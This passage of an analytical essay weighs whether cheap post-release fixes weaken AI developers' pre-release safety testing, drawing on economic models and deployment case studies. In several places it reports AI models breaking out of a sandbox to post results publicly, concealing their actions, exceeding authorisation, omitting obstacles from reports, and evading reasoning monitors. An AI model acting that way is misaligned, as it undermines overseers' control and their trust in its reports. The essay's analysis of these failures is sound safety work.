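where B is the number of bugs at the start, D(t) the number found by time t, and α(t) the rate of discovery for each remaining bug. Before release, α depends on the company's testers. Afterwards it depends on the number of users, the share of them who send reports, and how much each one contributes. If 1,000 bugs remain and the testers find 2% of them a day, they find 20 on the first day. A large user base that finds 10% a day would find 100.

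August and Niculescu also include the company's cost of lost goodwill, which accrues faster when there are more bugs or more users. A bug therefore does less damage if the company catches it before the product becomes popular. Unexpectedly, when users report more bugs, it is sometimes better for the company to release later. This may be because the company can spend longer on its own tests and still fix the remaining bugs quickly with its users' help.

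Their examples of reporting are programs such as Mozilla's, which received 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. Crash reports are a poor guide to AI faults, because a program can detect that it has crashed but not that it has flattered a user. Users' ratings had even encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. A developer who relies on users to find such problems may overestimate the rate of discovery.

### Hosted software

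*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) extended the earlier work on release timing to companies that host the software they sell. In its model, the host bears a larger share of the cost of defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The host's best strategy is nevertheless to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them, and it makes a larger profit than the vendor.

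In the earlier calculation, a larger share of the harm always makes testing more attractive if everything else stays the same. But hosting also speeds up repair. Suppose a vendor bears 30% of the harm, and its customers take 20 days to install a patch. Releasing untested costs it 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 40) = $2.42 million, so it tests. A host bears 70% but can repair every copy within 3 days. Releasing untested costs it 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.7 × 6) = $0.86 million, so it doesn't test, because the faster repair outweighs its larger share of the harm.

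In this example, the host's untested release costs everyone together $1.22 million, compared with $1 million if the host tested first. An untested release by the vendor would cost everyone $8.02 million. Choudhary and Zhang find that the host may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient, although it leaves more than the vendor does. So releasing a hosted product early is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

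The result depends on the repair working. If a developer suppresses a fault with an added instruction and the fault returns when users rephrase their questions, the fault causes harm over several 3-day periods instead of one.

### Paying for repairs that last

*Incentivizing Deep Fixes in Software Economies* (Rao, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between deep and shallow fixes. A deep fix corrects the root cause of a bug, so that another bug with the same cause appears only after a long time or never. A shallow fix suppresses the symptoms, and related bugs may soon follow. The distinction is similar to that between removing a fault from an AI model and suppressing it.

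In the example with the 4-day harm, suppose a shallow fix costs $0.1 million and a deep one $3 million. Including its share of the harm, the developer pays $4.1 million with the shallow fix and $7 million with the deep one. If the fault returns once after a shallow fix, the developer's total doubles to $8.2 million. The deep fix is therefore better for the developer if the chance of the fault returning is above about 71%. When costs to everyone are counted, the initial totals are $8.1 million for the shallow fix and $11 million for the deep one, and the deep fix is worthwhile if that chance is above about 36%. Between 36% and 71%, the developer chooses the shallow fix although the deep one would be better overall.

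Rao and colleagues study a market in which users report bugs and offer money for repairs, and independent programmers decide which repairs to submit. If programmers are paid once, on delivery, they earn as much for hiding a symptom as for removing its cause, so the researchers propose paying in instalments. If another programmer later submits a fix that handles the same bugs and more, the remaining instalments go to that programmer instead.

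If a repair earns $1,000 in ten monthly instalments, a shallow fix that somebody replaces after three months earns $300, and the other $700 is added to the reward for the deeper fix. A programmer who expects competition therefore has a reason to look for the root cause from the start. The buyer doesn't have to understand the code, because the scheme uses only what an outsider can observe, such as how many reported bugs a fix resolves and how soon the next bug appears.

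In simulations, paying programmers in instalments encouraged deeper fixes, and passing unpaid instalments on to the next programmer worked even better. Stopping payment when a deeper fix arrived made users better off across a range of conditions. Single payments could also produce deep fixes, but only when rewards were low, and users had to wait a long time. The simulated programmers responded to their competitors' average behaviour, which makes a large market simple enough to simulate. Real programmers might exploit the scheme in ways the simulations leave out.

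Nobody can buy a repair to a hosted model's weights from an independent programmer, but a large customer could apply the same idea in its contract with the provider. Without needing access to the weights, it could withhold part of its fee until six months had passed without a fault recurring, even under rephrased prompts.

Repairs can also create faults. Rao and colleagues cite Wright and Zia, who studied 277 coding projects at 15 companies and found that each round of fixes had a 20 to 50% chance of introducing new bugs. If every repair in the $0.1 million example had a 20% chance of causing an equally harmful fault, the developer would need 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 repairs on average. The expected cost of releasing without testing would rise from $0.82 million to $1.025 million, just enough to make testing worthwhile. At 50%, it would be $1.64 million. Most new bugs are probably less harmful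 than the fault that prompted the repair, so these figures are upper estimates.

### When another company does the repairs

In the economic models so far, the company that releases the product also pays for the repairs. With AI, a provider often sells a general model to other companies, which adapt it for law, medicine or travel and correct some of its faults themselves. A provider that expects its customers to correct faults may put less work into safety.

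Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this relationship with one provider and one specialist company. (Laufer and Kleinberg also worked on the study of model families on Hugging Face.) The provider brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, and the two companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. In the simplest version, their payoffs are

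provider: δ β₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the provider's share of the revenue and the squared terms are the costs of making the model safer.

With an even split, δ is 0.5. The specialist does best by adding 0.25 to whatever level it receives, and the provider does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. If the provider contributed less, the final level would fall by the same amount, which would reduce the provider's revenue.

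Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the companies reach without the rule. The provider can then contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference and still makes a tiny profit of 0.0049 by doing so. The provider's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

| Required level | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
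|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger than in this example. If the companies split the revenue evenly, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a requirement of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. In a version with three specialists, a single rule lowers safety in two of the three fields.

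A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, because the product must then be at least as safe as before. The last row of the table shows that rules on both companies can even benefit both. Each would gain if both invested more, but without binding rules, neither can trust the other to do so once it has made its own investment.

### A model in which weak rules do no harm

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion from a model with one provider and several competing companies, or firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the provider's model for a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The provider first invests in safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms do their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

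a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of the provider's safety data and k the amount of the firm's own. The provider's data is less relevant to the firm's work, so the exponent ρ is below 1. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the cost of imperfect safety, and β describes how quickly more data reduces it.

Each extra example of safety data helps less than the one before but costs the same, so every firm has a target level T at which it stops. It adds

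k = max(0, T − n^ρ)

If the target is 100 and the provider's training is worth 40 to the firm, the firm adds 60. If the provider's contribution falls to 30, the firm adds 70. A rule requiring a total of 90 therefore changes nothing, and a rule requiring 120 raises the total to at least 120. Tsoy proves that setting a minimum level for the firms never reduces the provider's investment.

The provider may still invest too little. Its training helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees it negotiates after spending the money. Suppose extra training would cost $150,000 and save ten firms $20,000 each. If the provider can capture half of the savings, it would earn $100,000, which is less than the training costs. It therefore doesn't do the training, although the industry as a whole would gain $50,000. The firms would be willing to pay for the training together, but each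 negotiates separately.

The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each firm take sales from its rivals. This doesn't mean they invest too much for the public, since total profit leaves out consumers. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes what consumers gain from the products but not the direct harm they suffer in accidents.

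### Why the two models disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring occurs because Laufer and colleagues' model simplifies costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. The simplified costs seem to matter most.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream companies | One specialist in the basic version | Several competing firms |
| Their response without a rule | Add a fixed amount to what they receive | Top the model up to a target |
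| When the companies settle the money | Before the provider invests | After the provider invests |
| Effect of a weak rule on them alone | Can lower safety | None |

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist makes up for a careless provider only when a rule forces it to, so the rule gives the provider a new way to save money. In Tsoy's model, firms already do this without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing, which is enough by itself to keep it from backfiring. Competition matters less, because in Tsoy's approximation a firm's safety investment doesn't depend on its rivals' investment.

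The timing of the payments adds to this effect. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider keeps its agreed share of the revenue even after it cuts its contribution. The provider in Tsoy's model negotiates its fee after making its contribution, so firms that have to do more of the work themselves will pay less.

Which model fits better depends on how downstream companies behave. A hospital supplier that keeps testing and correcting its finished product until it meets a fixed standard resembles Tsoy's firms. A small company that spends the same safety budget whichever model it buys is more like Laufer and colleagues' specialist. Both types probably exist, and neither paper tests its assumptions on data from real companies. A regulator who doesn't know which type is more common can avoid the risk by regulating the provider as well, or by setting the downstream standard above what companies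 already achieve.

Tsoy's model also qualifies the opening calculation, which depended heavily on the developer's share of the harm. In an extension, Tsoy divides the existing liability for accidents between the provider and the firms. Safety and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover its part. Harm to paying customers can therefore lower the price a developer can charge, even if the law assigns that harm to somebody else. An untested release is too attractive because of the harm to people outside the contract, which can't affect the developer in this way.

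Such harm matters most in catastrophes, where a cheap repair afterwards would not help the victims. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes and considers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer is worth $5 billion. The expected damage is $10 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 million. It would not pay $1 million for a test, even if it were legally liable for all the damage.

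*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models when to release an AI model that can help people both attack and defend software. The best waiting period before release shrinks in steps as delay becomes more expensive, and it grows with the jump in capability. By the paper's estimates, most of the improvement from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in attacking software, above all in writing code that exploits a known flaw. A longer wait may be justified for such a release even if the developer can patch its own model within hours, because attackers target software that belongs to other people, who need time to repair it.

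## Whether cheap fixes weaken safety work before release

The economic models predict that a seller who can repair a product cheaply will sometimes test it less, but that doesn't mean AI developers do this. A developer may also skip a test because a rival is about to launch, or because nobody has thought of the test or knows how to build it. The worry about cheap fixes is easier to judge one premise at a time, because some premises have much better support than others.

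### The argument in five premises

1. A fix after release costs the developer little, even with testing and side effects included.
2. The fix works.
3. It reaches the people whom the fault affects.
4. The developer escapes much of the harm that the fault does in the meantime.
5. Without the prospect of a fix, the developer would have tested more.

Therefore, cheap fixes weaken safety work before release.

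If premises 1 to 4 are true, a developer has a reason to test less. Premise 5 is that the developer acts on that reason. The conclusion is only about how much the developer tests. Testing less can still be right if the tests cost more than they save.

Some fixes have been quick. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on the same day that it judged the model's flattery unacceptable. Testing a fix properly takes longer, since even weeks of tests can miss the harm from a single line, as they did with Claude Code's prompt. The developer also doesn't deal with all the side effects, because when an update breaks a customer's program, the customer usually has to repair it. A fix can therefore take the developer little effort but create a lot of work in total, and the argument that easy fixes weaken safety work before release depends only on the developer's effort.

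Fixes also work fairly well against narrow faults, such as a single jailbreak technique. But many small patches to the weights only suppress a fault, which can later return. This weakens premise 2, but it is only partly reassuring, because a developer has to decide how much to test based on whether it expects later fixes to last. A developer that trusts patches too much would test too little and then repair the fault badly.

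Premise 3 holds for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, whose users may never install a correction, so the argument as stated applies only to hosted models. A company that publishes weights may also test too little, but that would be because most of the harm falls on other people, not because fixes are cheap.

Developers escape some of the harm, especially when the victims are not their customers, but not all of it. The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led to export controls that kept the model offline for 19 days. A fault that alarms a government can cost a developer far more than the tests that would have found it. Premise 4 is more plausible for slow, scattered damage, such as bad advice that nobody traces back to the model.

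Premise 5, the last, is the weakest. OpenAI launched GPT-4o's sycophantic update over its testers' doubts and rolled it back within days. This case would support the premise if OpenAI's staff had considered a longer check and dropped it because a rollback was easy, but nothing in the company's account suggests that they did. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, so another month of the same tests would probably have given the same results.

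### The case for learning from release

OpenAI, by contrast, treats release as part of its safety work. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches how people use it and improves the safeguards. The company writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is gradual, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Cheap fixes help because a developer can learn from a fault and then remove it.

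In the same document, OpenAI says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and it allows for limiting a dangerous model to trusted users or a controlled setting.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post the results of one benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour.

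OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

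This evidence supports limited, monitored use better than it supports public release. OpenAI found these faults during monitored use by its own employees, and it still couldn't undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The method was a harmless improvement in training, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

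Incidents can also improve the tests for later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company used an incident involving Hugging Face to design a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known fault, but the test provides little evidence about variants it doesn't contain. Later the same month, OpenAI held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it took unauthorised actions.

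Critics mostly accept that developers learn from releasing models, but disagree about when release is safe. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports the policy for current systems with proper precautions, but only "if you use it in part to figure out when to stop". He also thinks developers who keep control of a model can responsibly release it more aggressively, because they have better options if something goes wrong. He thus openly accepts part of the danger described in the five premises. His main worry is a sudden jump in capability, when the old precautions may stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

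Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar objection in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He thinks iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, added that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it.

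Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a different complaint, about how OpenAI explains its caution over GPT-2, a model from 2019. OpenAI now attributes that caution to its old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage, who was at the company at the time, says GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment. He thinks the new account treats concerns as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If he is right, easy fixes may weaken safety work after the tests, when a company has a worrying but inconclusive result and has to decide whether to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

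### Which faults users can help to find

How much harm a fault does before anyone acts depends on how often people report it. Suppose a share q of the harmful cases leads to a report, and the developer acts after k reports. The expected number of harmful cases before it acts is

k / q

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the result can vary.

| Fault | Share of cases reported (q) | Reports needed (k) | Expected cases before the developer acts |
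|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, after public release | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong drug doses, after public release | 1 in 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Unauthorised actions, under close monitoring | 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised actions that the model conceals | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula because having more users brings reports sooner, but the same number of cases occurs before they arrive. A small trial therefore reduces this part of the harm only if somebody watches it more closely than they would watch a public release. A small trial does reduce the harm that continues while engineers prepare the fix, because that harm grows with the number of users.

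A million flattering answers may be tolerable if each does little damage and the developer can stop them within days. So may overlong answers, needless refusals or GPT-5.5's goblins. Users can see these faults, and most of the people affected lose little by the delay. But 250 wrong doses are not tolerable, and help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe the first time, when even a quick fix afterwards could only help prevent another.

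OpenAI made a similar distinction after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It relies on extensive tests before launch for severe risks it already knows about, but expects real use to help find subtle or new problems, such as changes in tone. It is hard to know in advance which kind of fault a model has. Several testers had worried about GPT-4o's tone and style, and the update turned out to encourage anger and impulsive actions.

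Hidden faults are harder for both approaches. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's system card for those models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when tested, pre-release results are less reliable and evidence from real use matters more. But if it can also evade monitors, the developer may miss the fault in real use too.

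### Two releases that OpenAI held up

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, even though it hosts its leading models and could have released them early and added safeguards later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading AI company has committed to such a slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. The company began the rollout a few days after the announcement, about four weeks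 after the slowdown became public.

OpenAI started the rollout with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days. A first stage that short can reveal constant faults but will probably miss rare ones.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case because OpenAI decided against the release. The company had planned to launch it in October, but announced on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during its tasks, and used outside services in ways that went beyond its assignment without asking.

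News organisations described the decision differently. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release it. By any of these descriptions, OpenAI did not launch the model with a plan to patch it later.

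These were bad faults to leave for users to find, because people can't easily report an action the model has concealed from them, and OpenAI can't undo what a model has already done on somebody else's website. The decision therefore fits the view that developers rely on later fixes for mild, visible faults and test more carefully for others.

It also came at an unusual time. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Another such incident would have been very damaging to the company, so premise 4 was probably false in this case.

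One withheld model is enough to show that developers don't always release first and repair later, but they may still tend to test less when models are easy to fix after release. Public evidence is also one-sided, because a company may announce that it has withheld a model but has no reason to announce that it skipped a test.

### When no later fix will reach the users

If developers of open-weight models do more before release because they can't repair copies afterwards, that would be some evidence for premise 5. Tse and colleagues recommend that they do. In their framework, they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a host can restrict access and monitor use. They would also judge the open-weight model by what a well-funded attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning, while a host can judge its system in the form users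 will encounter.

Under the framework, control after release can justify a higher risk threshold before release, provided the host manages its risks effectively. This recommendation is about how much risk to accept and doesn't imply that a host should run fewer tests. The host still needs tests to know whether a model falls above or below the threshold.

Tse and colleagues describe a middle category between full release and no release, in which the developer opens access in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI broadened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until it published them, Z.AI could still correct the model for everyone.

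Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it gets from a prompt or a search tool, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability.

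Open-weight developers have a special reason to filter training data before release, because they can't recall their models. But companies that host their own models are interested in filtering too. Anthropic published research on it in 2025, even though it can add classifiers to its models at any time. Filtering by an open-weight developer would therefore be only weak evidence for premise 5.

### Cases that point the other way

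OpenAI has also launched models with faults it knew about. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT although the model had done worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, and promised to investigate the difference. Of these cases, this is the closest to releasing first and checking later. OpenAI had not cut the testing, since it had run the test and published the result, but it put off finding out what the result meant.

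OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. As Mowshowitz recounts, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles, in a milder form, the concealment that was part of why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also seen that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it partly solved the problem by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was any better than GPT-6.1.

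A developer can also correct its safety report after release. On 22 September, about three weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had run the original evaluation with a wrong setting. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added new results. Anyone who relied on the original health scores in those weeks had the wrong numbers.

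OpenAI came closest to openly replacing early tests with later measures when it decided to use its terms of service to address the risk of AI persuading and manipulating people. In April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception" seemed a mistake and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher found the decision reasonable and said this risk is difficult to evaluate before release. If so, OpenAI may have turned to later enforcement because the tests were poor, regardless of what enforcement costs.

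Competition is another possible explanation for weaker safety work before release. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Axios quotes a passage from the new policy about what happens if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to shorten its tests even if every repair after release is expensive.

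### How to measure the effect

None of these cases can show that cheap fixes caused a developer to test less. For example, nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o if a rollback had been impossible. The cases are also a poor sample, because most come from one company that publishes a good deal about its failures. The economic models can't show the effect either, because they derive it from assumptions about costs rather than from measurements of any AI developer's testing time.

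A useful study would compare pre-release testing before and after patching becomes easier, for models that benefit from the change and models that don't. Suppose a company tests both its hosted and its open-weight models for 60 days, then develops a faster way to patch the hosted ones. A year later, it tests hosted models for 35 days and open-weight models for 50. Competition or better testing tools could explain the 10-day drop in both. The additional 15-day drop for hosted models would be an estimate of the effect of easier patching.

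The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed for the hosted models alone, such as a new law or a rival's launch. Days are also a crude measure of testing, because a company with more computing power can run more tests in less time. Researchers would need to know which tests the company ran, how many hours its experts spent with each model, and how often a bad result delayed a launch. They would also have to compare models of similar capability, because a developer has good reason to spend longer testing a model that can break into well-protected systems.
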